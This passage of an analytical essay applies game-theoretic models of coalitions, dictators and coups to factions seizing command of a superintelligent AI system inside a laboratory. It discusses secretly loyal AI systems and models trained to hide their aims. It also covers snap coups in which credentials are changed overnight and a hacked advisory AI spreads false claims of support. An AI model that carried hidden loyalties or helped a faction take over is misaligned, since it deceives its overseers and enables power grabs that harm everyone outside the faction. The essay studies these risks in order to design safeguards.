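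If a fifth person with power 20 joins, the group of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 is self-enforcing, because the four weaker members have 22 between them, just enough to hold the strongest in check. If any of the four dies or resigns, the strongest has a majority and rules alone. If the strongest dies, the three weakest expel the 10. The 2008 paper uses this example to discuss Stalin's Politburo, with the security chief Lavrenti Beria as the 10 after Stalin's death. Losing one person can do as much damage in a group of equals. Thirty-one people of nearly equal power are safe, but if one resigns, fifteen of the remaining thirty can expel the rest. A resignation in protest, the usual last resort of safety staff, could therefore make things much worse for the colleagues who stay.

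A two-thirds rule gives different results, and not always gentler ones. If three members have powers 3, 4 and 5, the two stronger ones hold 9 of the 12, enough to expel the weakest. They then stop, because neither has two thirds of the remaining 9. But with the others at 3 and 4, the strongest member would need more than 14 to rule alone, twice as much as under majority rule. If he had 10, he would need a partner to expel anyone, and neither of the others would help him, because he could then expel the partner too. All three would survive. The two-thirds rule gives a group more time to react to one member's rise, but possibly at the expense of its weakest member.

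Mergers are risky for a related reason. Under majority rule, when two self-enforcing groups of unequal power combine, the combined group cannot be self-enforcing, because the stronger one holds more than half the total power and can remove the weaker without setting off a further purge among its own members. This applies to a company's leadership joining a government project and to laboratories merging under something like the "Demis plan". If two groups of seven leaders with roughly equal power merge, the resulting group of fourteen shrinks to seven, who may come from both sides.

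### What the model takes for granted

All of these results assume that members know one another's power. That is doubtful in a laboratory, where one person can gain credentials or alter the system's training in secret. Three people who believe their powers are 3, 4 and 5 may really have 3, 4 and 8. Uncertainty could also prevent a purge, because people who can't tell who would survive the next round may prefer not to start one. This is close to Bostrom's original intuition, and it suggests that his unravelling argument works best under such uncertainty.

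The model also simplifies by adding up people's power. If one person holds all the credentials and another controls the electricity supply, neither can run the system without the other. Neither then has an effective majority, so the two can form a stable group even if one is much stronger on paper. The same goes for researchers whose skills nobody else has. The prize in the model also stays the same size however many people are purged, but a laboratory that expelled half its researchers before the AI could replace them might lose its lead.

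The model also has no outside enforcer to hold members to their agreements. *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), by the political scientist William Riker, argues that winning coalitions tend to be no larger than they need to be, which for a hundred people with equal votes means fifty-one. With a binding agreement, those fifty-one could take power and stop there. Without one, thirty-one of them would push out the other twenty, so the smallest group that could take power and stay together is sixty-three. Acemoglu and his colleagues therefore find larger ruling coalitions where institutions are weak than where they are strong.

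*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) assumes the opposite, that once people have signed an agreement, they act as a single player who maximises their joint reward, and they never reopen the division. The paper acknowledges that such a coalition has no internal politics and that letting its members renegotiate would probably change the results materially. For a laboratory, the realistic case may be between these two assumptions, since a decisive lead would weaken the courts without necessarily removing them.

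AI might be the missing enforcer. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions built on AGI could faithfully pursue an agreed set of values until an outside force intervened. If the conspirators could hand their agreement to such an institution, Bostrom's endnote would be right and the purging would stop wherever they chose. They would still have to trust whoever set it up, and in the meantime each could gain by delaying.

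People in the model also have no friends or ideals, and care only about whether they are in the final group and how much they get. Selectorate theory, by contrast, gives supporters some personal affinity with a leader. Such attachments seem hard to leave out for a laboratory, since many staff joined because they believed in its stated purpose. A group of sixty is stable if every member would refuse on principle to betray the others.

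Friendship among only some of the members can make a purge possible. Seven near-equals are safe because if four expelled the other three, three of those four would soon expel the fourth. But if four of the seven are close friends who would never turn on one another, they can purge the rest without that risk. The most dangerous faction in a laboratory may therefore be one whose members trust each other, such as a founder and the colleagues who have followed her from one company to the next, or a safety team with a strong common purpose.

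Finally, in the model, expelled members never return, whereas a dismissed researcher might come back with the support of a rival or the government. If expelled members can do that much harm, the survivors gain less from a purge and may keep the group at a size that would collapse in the model. Like the researcher's outside job offers, this protection weakens as the lead grows.

The model is hard to test against history because there is no independent measure of power. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones, and Rome's First Triumvirate seems to fit. It held while Crassus lived, and four years after his death in 53 BC Caesar and Pompey were at war. But in the Second Triumvirate, Octavian pushed out Lepidus and later fought Antony. One could explain this by assuming that Octavian had grown stronger, but a similar assumption could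 explain the breakup of any group of three. The sizes 3, 7, 15 and 31 are best read as showing how stability can depend on small differences, not as numbers to look for in a real organisation.

### When the rules can change too

The expulsion rule is fixed in the 2008 model, but whoever wins a struggle over command can probably change the rules. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model such changes in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). The current decision-makers choose the next set of rules or members, which determines who makes the decision after that. For example, a club that admits new members gives them a vote on whom to admit next.

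One of their examples is an absolute monarchy in which both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy. The elite keeps the absolute monarchy anyway, because a constitutional one would give the middle class enough influence to move on to full democracy, which the elite likes least. As with coalitions, an arrangement is stable when the alternatives that enough people prefer to it are themselves unstable.

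A laboratory's board might face the same choice over a government representative. It could want one official on the board as protection from its own chief executive, but refuse for fear that the official would help bring in others until the government ran the project. Such fears are less dramatic than a purge, but they could keep a group from adopting safeguards that most of its members want.

Their *Political Economy in a Changing World* (2015) allows the balance of power to shift over time, in ways people may or may not foresee. One application works out when the presence of radical groups that may grow stronger leads to repression, including repression of less radical groups. Similarly, a laboratory's leadership might purge a faction because of the power that faction could have next year, with a new generation of models, and purge moderate critics along with it.

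Other economists have studied whether a voting rule would survive a vote on its own replacement. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) proves that, under what it calls the pessimistic approach and with ties going to the existing rule, three kinds of rule always survive: dictatorship, a three-person oligarchy in which any two decide, and a quasi-dictatorship, in which one person's consent is always necessary and he needs the support of one other. For certain sets of alternative rules, these are the only ones that survive. A group of three is stable here for a different reason, since members vote only on the rule and do not expel one another. But the result is a warning about letting a group amend its own charter freely, because the rules that last may be the ones that leave very few people in charge.

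Dictators commonly give loyalists posts that call for competence, according to *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on how dictators respond to palace coups, crumbling coalitions and mass protest. This makes sense if able colleagues are also dangerous to the leader. In a race to build superintelligence, it would hurt a group's progress, at least until the AI could supply the missing competence.

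### Do people think this far ahead?

The stability of 3, 4 and 5 depends on the weakest member looking two steps ahead. If he looks only one step ahead, he will want to expel the strongest, because his own share would rise from 25% to about 43%. The remaining partner would then expel him and take everything. Short-sighted people are therefore more likely to end up under one ruler. The economist Gordon Tullock expected juntas to tend towards personal rule. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that he was right in a version of their model without a fixed end, when members care little enough about the future.

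Experimenters have tested a simplified form of the coalition game with real players. The players had different amounts of power, and the winning coalition divided a prize in proportion to its members' power. Players chose partners fairly rationally, especially when they knew that many opponents were using short-sighted strategies. With practice, their choices moved closer to what the model predicts for far-sighted players. People who take command of a decisive AI system would not get practice rounds, though some would have long experience of office politics, and they might ask the AI for advice.

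In another set of experiments, small groups repeatedly divided a budget. In one version the person proposing the division kept that role as long as a majority supported him, and in the other the role passed at random. Standard theory, which assumes that players ignore the past, predicted the same results in both. Instead, the groups formed lasting coalitions, keeping the same partners and shares from round to round, and these were more stable and less equal when the proposer could keep his role. The theory can account for such coalitions if players remember just the most recent person to break ranks.

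This kind of memory could hold together a group that the coalition model predicts would purge itself, because a member who betrays one partner will have trouble finding the next. But a reputation for betrayal does harm only if there are further power struggles, and a faction that expects its next purge to give it permanent control has much less to fear from that reputation.

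## Sharing power when nobody can enforce the bargain

Allies who expect a faction's next victory to be final have to consider whether it will keep its promises afterwards. Suppose a chief executive needs her head of security and her lead researchers to help her shut the board out of the AI system. She promises each of them a permanent say in how the group uses it. Once they have changed the credentials, she may no longer need them, and no court will be able to make her keep her promise. This is a commitment problem, in which people don't believe a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. If her allies see this in time, they may refuse to help her.

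*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016), a review of the field, shows that such promises are common in dictatorships. A ruler offers the army money and privileges for putting down a revolt, then withdraws them afterwards. An elite redistributes wealth under threat of revolution and stops when the danger passes. In both cases, what the other side does in return for the promise makes it safe to break.

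### How a leader outgrows her allies

Milan Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) models this process. A dictator shares power with a group of allies. She wants a larger share, partly because each gain makes her harder to remove. The allies can punish her only by revolting, and a revolt may fail. They also cannot always tell whether she is moving her own people into key posts, hiding money, or doing nothing wrong.

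A simplified example shows why the allies may let her get away with it. Say they hold 60 units of power and she holds 40. A successful revolt restores that division, and a failed one leaves the allies with nothing. She secretly takes 10 units. A revolt now would succeed 85% of the time, so it is worth 0.85 × 60 = 51 to the allies, slightly more than the 50 they have left. If they were certain she had done this, they would revolt. But if they are only 70% sure, doing nothing is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 53, and they wait. They would have to be more than 90% sure before a revolt made sense.

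She then takes another 10 units, and a revolt's chance of success falls to 60%. Now the allies discover everything. A revolt is worth 36 to them and they still have 40, so they stay quiet even though they have proof, and from then on she can take power openly.

Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the leader's allies can still credibly threaten to remove her, and established once they can't. Some leaders never reach the established stage, because their allies sometimes catch a power grab in time and sometimes revolt over a false alarm. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik looked at 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16.

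The two-thirds figure leaves out everyone who died in office or stepped down according to the rules, so it doesn't mean that insiders overthrow two dictators in three. Coups account for a much smaller share of regime collapses, since a coup often replaces the ruler and leaves the system in place. Paine, in a paper on power-sharing, cites a count in which coups caused 35% of the collapses of authoritarian regimes since 1945, more than any other cause. Similarly, lieutenants in a winning laboratory might overthrow the chief executive while outsiders noticed no change in who dominated them.

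Secrecy may matter less in ordinary dictatorships than it does in the model. When a president dismisses three generals, the remaining generals know about it, but they hold back because each would rather someone else took the risk of acting. A laboratory's leader can hide more, since credentials and training are easier to tamper with in secret. If a new generation of AI models greatly increases what its controller can do, she could also go from contested to established in one release rather than in several steps.

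### Why a leader might want a council that can remove her

A leader who will one day be too strong to punish has trouble recruiting allies today, so she can benefit from making herself easier to punish. Myerson (2008) develops this idea in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, and Gehlbach and colleagues present a small version with one leader, two allies and two crises.

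In a numerical example of the small version, helping the leader through a crisis costs an ally 3. She survives if both allies help and falls if neither does. If only one helps, she survives with a probability that represents her own strength. If she survives both crises, she gets 5 and each ally gets 4 for being on the winning side. Helping twice costs an ally 6, so he needs at least 2 more in pay, which she can hand over or withhold between the crises. Paying both allies leaves her with 1.

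In this model, a council's only function is to let each ally see whether she has paid the other. The table shows her best choice after the first crisis.

| Her chance of surviving with one ally | Without a council | With a council |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Pays both, keeps 1 | Pays both, keeps 1 |
| 70% | Cheats one, expects 1.5 | Pays both, keeps 1 |
| 80% | Cheats both, keeps 5 | Cheats both, keeps 5 |

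At 70% without a council, she does better by cheating one ally, because the other doesn't know and goes on helping. With a council, both would abandon her if she cheated one, so she pays both. At 80%, the council no longer deters her. An ally who helps alone now expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, more than the 3 he gives up by helping, so he helps in the second crisis however she has treated him. But both allies foresee that she won't pay, so neither helps in the first crisis and she falls, which leaves her worse off than she would be with a council at 70%.

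Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that institutions help leaders of intermediate power. Weak leaders keep their promises anyway, and this kind of council can't hold very strong ones to theirs. The model keeps the leader's strength fixed, however, and AI could change it between the two crises. Allies might help a leader who has a 50% chance of surviving a crisis without one of them, then find by the second crisis that the AI system has raised that chance to 80%.

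In Myerson's own model, the ruler of an island collects a steady income and needs captains to fight challengers, who arrive at random. The captains risk their lives in battle and expect pay in peacetime, when the ruler is tempted to drop some of them. An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately, so the others don't find out when she cheats one, but in a court they do. A weak court can only withhold its support when the next challenger arrives, while a strong court can bring the ruler down at once.

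In Myerson's worked example, the ruler's income is 90 and she expects a challenger about once every five years. When the competing rulers all have strong courts, meaning courts that can depose them, each ends up with 30 captains and pays them 75 of the 90. A ruler with a weak court can't recruit any captains against such a rival. Captains know that after victory, keeping all the income until the next challenger came would be worth 360 to her, while paying captains to defend her would be worth at most about 109. Her promise to pay them is believable only if breaking it would get her removed immediately. Myerson finds that, under fairly general conditions, a leader bidding for power does better with a strong court.

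This should give some comfort to anyone who worries about a single person commanding superintelligence, since a would-be ruler has a selfish reason to accept limits. The reason depends on competition, though. Myerson says that the weakness of absolute rule in his model comes from assuming that every regime eventually faces outside challengers and then needs its captains' willing help. He doesn't consider a ruler with no rivals left, but one can put her into his equations. The largest fraction of income that a ruler with a weak court can credibly promise is

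$$\frac{p\,\lambda}{\delta+\lambda},$$

where $p$ is her chance of winning a battle, $\lambda$ is the average number of challengers per year and $\delta$ is the rate at which she discounts the future. With even odds in battle and a discount rate of 5%, she can promise up to 40% when a challenger comes every five years. If one comes every hundred years, the figure is about 8%. With no challengers it is zero. A strong court could still hold her to the bargain, because its threat doesn't depend on outsiders, but its members would have to keep the practical means of removing her after the last rival had gone.

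Replacing the ruler with a committee of equals doesn't solve this. In Myerson's example, captains who share the income equally form smaller groups than a ruler would recruit, 18 instead of 30, because each new member takes a full share from the others. If challengers come less often than once in twenty years, each group always wants to be smaller than its rivals, and the only equilibrium size is zero. The winners of a race for superintelligence would have no rivals to fight, so they would need some other reason to keep one another in the group, such as the fear that one purge would lead to another.

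Myerson regards Stalin and Ivan the Terrible as exceptions, whose early supporters must have misjudged what they would do with power. Such misjudgment may be common among people who help someone gain command of a superintelligence, because they would have no earlier cases to learn from.

A court also protects only the people its members care about. Myerson points out that a leader can cheat outsiders without losing her courtiers' trust, unless the courtiers see the cheating as a sign of how she will treat them. He thinks formal constitutions get some of their force this way, because a leader who has always sworn to obey the constitution alarms her own supporters when she breaks it. A laboratory's public promises might bind its leader in the same way if the staff who hold the credentials would take a broken promise to the public as a warning to themselves.

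### Seeing what the leader does, and being able to act on it

Ruling councils, party committees and legislatures are common even in harsh dictatorships. Boix and Svolik (2009 working paper; revised and published 2013) explain why a ruler might keep a body that limits her. Regular meetings let allies check whether she is keeping the bargain, so she can't cheat them as easily and they are less likely to revolt over a misunderstanding. But a council works only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. If they can't remove her, finding out sooner that she has broken the bargain doesn't help them.

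A body that controls appointments may make a power-sharing bargain more credible than one that only meets. Magaloni argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) that a dictator's bargain with the ruling clique becomes credible when a party actually controls who gets political posts and everyone expects the party to last. A laboratory's equivalent would be a committee that decides who holds the main credentials and that the chief executive cannot overrule. It is harder to make the members expect the committee to last. If they think one faction will soon make its control permanent, a seat on the committee next year is worth little to them.

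*Accessing the State*, a formal paper on limits to dictators' power, argues that an institution binds a leader only when it changes the balance of power between her and the elite. A minister who runs a real department gains money, prestige and followers of his own, and over time he becomes able to replace her, which makes the threat of rebellion credible. On this view, an advisory board with access to every log would do little to restrain a chief executive, while a deputy with his own staff, his own credentials and the ability to run the system would do much more.

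Sharing power is risky for a leader because any deputy she empowers could overthrow her. According to Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), a central idea of recent research is that rulers must share power to keep the support of people beyond their inner circle. A ruler who doesn't need that support can avoid sharing power and the risk that comes with it. Her allies' best protection is therefore to gain independent power while she still needs them. They could insist, for example, that two groups of staff each hold part of the keys needed to start a training run.

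### An AI system as the enforcer

The remedies so far all rely on people who are able and willing to punish the leader, but AI might remove the need for them. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how an institution built on AI could keep to an agreement. The parties would write down their aims in as much detail as they liked and train AI systems to interpret and apply them. They could also store exact, error-protected copies of the original systems and use them to check that later systems understood the agreement in the same way. According to the paper, such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

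The agreement might say that no one may retrain the system without the consent of five named people. An AI enforcer would watch every training run, change of credentials and shipment of chips in more detail than any human council could. If someone broke the rule, it would refuse the order, lock the offender out and tell the others. Human allies might hesitate out of fear or in the hope that someone else would act first, but the AI would have no stake in the quarrel and could respond within seconds. In the example of the leader who quietly took 10 units of power, it would almost certainly report the first theft, and the allies would revolt while it was still worthwhile.

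It is hard to decide who should build the AI enforcer, because whoever trains it, or can retrain it later, could make it secretly loyal to one side. The other parties can't just ask the enforcer, since a disloyal one would also claim to be loyal. They would need to inspect the training data, watch the training, test the finished system and confirm that the tested system is the one running on the chips. Few people have the skills for this, and in a laboratory most of them work for one of the parties.

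Each party could inspect the enforcer with its own experts and AI tools, and the enforcer could start only when all the parties were satisfied. The parties could then divide the keys for changing it so that no one could change it alone. These measures help, but the keyholders are another small group who could conspire. If five people hold keys and any three can change the enforcer, three of them can rewrite the pact together. If all five must agree, a serious mistake can't be corrected when one of them refuses, dies or is kidnapped.

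How much force the enforcer commands matters too. An enforcer that can only refuse to train or run a model without joint consent is fairly safe to build, but it can't stop a leader who has guards around the data centre and engineers able to install a different model. An enforcer with weapons could stop her, but it could also remove everyone else if the pact had a loophole or somebody gained control of the enforcer. Rulers have long faced this guardianship dilemma with their armies, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. If the enforcer is an AI system, the risk depends on whether its training worked rather than on whether guards are loyal.

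A system that reads every message to catch the leader cheating will also catch her allies planning to remove her. If the pact treats both as violations, the allies can no longer keep her honest by threatening to remove her. They would then rely entirely on the enforcer, so they would want to be very sure it is reliable before agreeing to the pact.

The parties would be foolish to trust an AI system to enforce a pact before it is reliable enough to do so. Once it is reliable enough, it may also be able to do the work for which the leader needed her allies, and then she has no reason to agree to the pact. There may be a period, perhaps a short one, when the system is reliable enough and the leader still needs her allies. The parties could improve their chances by dividing the keys and agreeing on inspection rules while human staff are still indispensable, and handing enforcement to an AI system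 later. To cancel the handover, a leader would then need the consent of people who still had the power to refuse.

### Agreeing before the winner is known

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper on the problems that very fast progress would bring, says that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion begins. One reason is that nobody yet knows who will win, so people who might end up with nothing have good reason to agree to share power as insurance. Once someone has won, they no longer need that insurance.

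If five factions each have an equal chance of gaining everything, they could fight or sign a pact that gives each a fifth. A faction that valued resources in proportion to their amount would be indifferent between a certain 20% and a 20% chance of the whole. Most people don't value resources that way, because a second palace adds less than the first. With superintelligence, the total might be so large that even a small part would buy almost everything a person could want.

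Suppose that owning a fraction $x$ of all resources is worth $x/(x+0.01)$ to a faction. Then 1% of the resources is worth 0.5, a fifth is worth about 0.95, and the whole is worth 0.99. Before the contest, the pact gives each faction a fifth, worth 0.95. Fighting gives it a 20% chance of the whole, worth 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.2, so everyone should sign. A faction that thought its chance of winning was 40% would sign too, since fighting would still be worth only about 0.4.

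Afterwards, the winner gains only 0.04 by breaking the pact. Abundance means she gives up little by sharing, so she would keep her word if breaking it carried more than about a 4% risk of losing everything. She might even keep it out of simple decency. But the gain is still positive, and if the risk falls to zero, she has no reason to share on payoffs alone.

The argument works only for people who mainly want things they can have enough of. According to Gehlbach and colleagues, models usually assume that rulers are motivated by political survival, ideology and rents, meaning the income that comes with power. Abundance makes rents easy to share, but it helps much less with survival and ideology.

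Someone with a strong ideology may want the whole future to follow certain principles. If a pact splits resources equally among five factions, her share is worth a fifth of the whole to her, so she will prefer to fight if she thinks her chance of winning is 40%. If all five factions are equally confident, their estimates add up to 200%, so at least some are wrong, but they will all still refuse the pact. She may also believe that the others would use their shares for evil, which makes the pact worth even less to her. Some ideological disputes can be settled by trade. For example, a faction that cares most about how people live on Earth could let another have most of the resources in space, but a faction that wants no one anywhere to live in a particular way could not accept such a division.

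Status is even harder to divide. Growth can make five equals rich, but only one of them can be first. Founders who have spent years competing with one another to build superintelligence may care about status more than they admit.

Fear probably does the most damage, because it can affect people who want nothing more than their fair share. A fifth of the world's resources is safe only if its owner can stop the others from taking it. If one faction commands the AI system and the others only own property, their property depends on that faction's goodwill. The others will therefore want a share of command too, and economic growth doesn't create more command to share. But giving another faction the power to stop the system also gives it a weapon, so even a leader who sincerely intends to share the wealth may refuse, fearing that her partners will use that power against her.

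Any pact made in advance would therefore have to divide command as well as resources, in ways the parties could check, such as joint keys, separate inspectors and perhaps an enforcer they had all tested. Shares and board seats divide legal title, which helps only while an outsider will enforce it. Negotiating a division of command would take time and require factions to discuss openly how they expect to betray one another. Few organisations do that willingly, especially while working together to beat a rival.

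## Replacing human supporters with AI systems

The allies in these bargains can ask for keys, vetoes and council seats because the leader needs their help. If an AI system can do their work and obeys her, she no longer has to bargain for their loyalty or worry that they will refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country, including an established democracy. Much of the reasoning also applies to a faction trying to seize a laboratory.

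### What people can do by refusing

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over their work, a government can't antagonise its police and soldiers too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Those forces could overthrow it, or stand aside while somebody else does. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, thinks dictators have more to fear from an army that stands aside than from one that overthrows them, because a competent army often survives a change of regime intact and so has little reason to fight for the ruler.

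Refusal can also undo a coup after it succeeds. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions soldiers in Ghana who took power and later handed it back to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with how they ran the country.

Officials and engineers can resist a leader without weapons. An official can delay an order, apply it narrowly or tell a journalist about it, and an engineer can go to the board if the chief executive asks them to alter a model in secret. Davidson adds that a leader who depends on many people has to justify each step in terms they can accept, which rules out the most brazen steps.

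The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or expose it. Suppose a plan needs twenty people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or telling someone. All twenty will go along only about 36% of the time. With a hundred people, that falls to less than 1%, and with five it rises to about 77%. Twenty copies of one AI model don't provide the same protection, because they will mostly respond alike, and whether they carry out the plan depends on how the model was trained.

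Roff made an early version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a blog post that draws on selectorate theory. A leader with automated police, she wrote, doesn't have to pay people to carry out violence, and can intimidate the rest of her coalition instead of rewarding it. A reader's comment under the post describes a version in which riot-control robots still need remote operators. The leader could use fewer operators than she had police and put them in a few buildings, where digital records track what they do and a handful of armed loyalists can supervise them. A leader could therefore need far fewer loyal people well before AI can do everything.

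### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought's report identifies three risk factors: an AI workforce openly loyal to the head of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access for a few people to the most capable systems.

According to the report, AI systems are unlikely to obey leaders slavishly by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But leaders can use their legitimate authority to ask for more obedience. In one scenario, a laboratory builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but lawful instructions, which could include instructions to tamper with the loyalties of the next system. In a military scenario,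 a government in a hurry trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority.

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its institution while advancing the interests of one person or group. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading laboratory, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government could also be behind it. At present, it would be hard to give a prominent model secret loyalties without anyone noticing. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but the deception is crude and easy to discover. Doing so could become easier if AI did most of the research, because fewer colleagues would be there to notice and disloyal systems could help build disloyal successors. These successors might eventually spread to the government and the army. Forethought concedes that detection will improve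 too, but is more concerned that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to find anything.

Exclusive access to advanced AI is dangerous even if no army or ministry uses AI. Forethought argues that power will concentrate inside a leading project because the company will restrict its systems as they become more dangerous, even for its own staff, while a chief executive or head of state can demand an exemption. Once AI does the researchers' work, they no longer need access. Senior leaders can also direct more of the company's computing power to their own projects, widening the gap between them and everyone else.

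In selectorate theory, replacing human supporters with AI reduces W, the number of supporters a leader must keep. Suppose a chief executive can act only if fifteen people cooperate: six researchers who know how to train the system, three administrators who hold the main credentials, the head of security, three directors, an executive at the cloud supplier and a manager at the power company. AI that can do the research replaces the six researchers. AI that runs the accounts and security replaces the administrators and the head of security. The directors also lose their influence, because nobody inside the laboratory would act on their votes. She now depends only on the two people at the outside suppliers. If she later acquires her own chips and power stations, with robots to run them, she will no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

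Under the simplified selectorate formula, a leader saves little on rewards by replacing supporters with AI unless the AI replaces people no leader could do without. The main benefit to her is that fewer people can stop her or talk. The report points out that a leader could replace even her closest allies with AI after a coup, so the people who help her begin this process could be replaced too.

### Moving before anyone can object

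A faction that acts quickly may not need to replace most of its opponents. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and says a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they kept other forces from intervening. Davidson explains this with Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that most soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded. They seize the radio station and claim the support of the senior generals, or they call the generals together, announce that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Each general may dislike the coup and still keep quiet because he doesn't know that the others dislike it too.

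Davidson argues that a sudden, or snap, coup needs only a minority of the forces. For example, 10% of an army's AI systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In one of the report's scenarios, officers hack an AI system that most of the army relies on for advice and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support.

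A snap coup in a laboratory could start with plotters changing the credentials overnight. In the morning, the chief executive announces that the board and the government support the new arrangements. Engineers who would have objected together see each other going to work as usual, and may stay quiet. They are in a better position than generals in a military coup if they can quickly find out what their colleagues think, so a plotter would want to shut down the company's internal chat. A laboratory is also harder to hold than a radio station, because a director can call the cloud supplier or the police over the next few days. The plotters are safest if the system can run without the cooperation of either.

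### The guardianship dilemma

Replacing human guards might also free a ruler from the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) models the dilemma with a ruler, a general and an outside threat, and finds it less severe than most scholars had assumed.

The ruler chooses a general with competence $\theta$ and gives him military resources $m$, so his strength is $\theta m$. Her own defences against a coup have strength 1, and the threat has strength $T$. The general beats an opponent with a probability equal to his share of their combined strength. Loyalty earns him a benefit $b$, and personal rule is worth 1, but he gets nothing from either unless he also defeats the threat. A coup costs him $c$. He stays loyal if

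$$b\,\frac{\theta m}{\theta m+T} \;\ge\; \frac{\theta m}{\theta m+1}\cdot\frac{\theta m}{\theta m+T} - c ,$$

which rearranges to

$$T \;\ge\; \frac{\theta m}{c}\left[\frac{\theta m}{\theta m+1}-(b+c)\right].$$

For a general with strength 4, a loyalty benefit of 0.5 and a coup cost of 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Outside threat | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
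| 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A general who takes power inherits the ruler's enemies, so a serious threat from them keeps him loyal. When both know how large the threat is, the ruler can always prevent a coup, though she may have to give the general a weaker army than she needs to meet the threat. In the model, coups happen only when the general knows more about the threat than she does. If she arms him against a threat she fears is large, and he learns that it is small, he has a strong army and little to fear after a coup.

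McMahon and Slantchev's formula can also be applied to a ruler who has outgrown all her enemies, a case they don't discuss. A decisive lead pushes $T$ towards zero. The general in the table would then rebel unless the ruler cut his strength from 4 to 1.5. The engineers and officers who run the AI system will probably also know how far behind the rivals are before a president does. So the moment of victory combines the two conditions that put the model's ruler in most danger, a small threat and a guardian who knows before she does that it is small.

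Rulers can also try to choose guardians who are unlikely to betray them. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin model a ruler whose minister may betray her to an enemy. A competent minister is better at seeing whether the enemy is weak, so he knows when doing nothing is to his advantage, and he costs more to keep loyal. The ruler therefore chooses someone less able, but she avoids a complete fool because he would waste resources on enemies who pose no danger. In a Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls this a "toy model" that illustrates how things work and isn't meant for precise forecasts.

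McMahon and Slantchev object that a minister's competence should also include the ability to beat the enemy. If it does, a ruler who hires an incompetent minister to save money is more likely to lose everything. In their own model, she always hires the most able general she can find, preferably from a group that does well under her rule, and keeps him loyal by limiting his resources. They support this by examining what happened to Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the Iran–Iraq War. Gehlbach and two co-authors are developing a theory in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to replace her.

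Obedient AI guards solve both problems only if the person who trains, updates and repairs them stays loyal. The guards don't want power for themselves, so the ruler can make them as strong and capable as she likes, but the person maintaining them has the general's strength without having to win over any soldiers. If his coup costs him 0.02 instead of 0.1, and nothing else in the example changes, only an outside threat of 56 or more will keep him loyal, compared with 8 for the general. Forethought describes a fictional case in which the US government appoints a Dr Reeves to run its central AI project, and he replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. By the time the president tries to use the technology in a conflict, the army's robots are secretly loyal to Reeves.

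The leader could divide the maintenance of her AI systems among several specialists, who would all have to conspire against her, but this brings back some of the supporters she hoped to do without. She could have other AI systems do the maintenance, but then she would have to trust the people who trained them. Even if those systems were trained by earlier AI systems, the chain leads back to the last generation that people trained by hand, so the people who worked on that generation could matter more than any later general.

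The leader again has to trade loyalty against competence when she appoints someone to check the work. An auditor skilled enough to find a hidden loyalty may also be able to plant one, and a trusted friend who doesn't understand the system will miss it. AI guards therefore move the danger from a large army to a few dozen technical people, who are easier to watch but individually much more dangerous.

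### Where people are still necessary

Forethought's report acknowledges that all three of its risk factors require AI far more capable than today's. The first two also require governments or armies to use it widely. Physical work may take longer to automate than research. The report cites a 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would still need significant advances to match people at every task. Until then, a leader needs people to repair chips, run power stations and serve as soldiers.

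A laboratory's leader may not need many armed supporters. Brooks argues in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* that focusing narrowly on civilian control of the army distracts from newer means of coercion that don't depend on the army. A leader who can read every message her opponents send may be able to stop them before anyone has to use force.

Opponents with comparable AI systems are a stronger obstacle. If the board, the safety team and the government all have systems as good as the chief executive's, automation helps them as much as it helps her. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had these capabilities. Inside one laboratory, however, all the factions probably use the same model, and whoever controls access to it can cut the others off. Comparable systems offer better protection when they run on separate hardware under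 separate owners.

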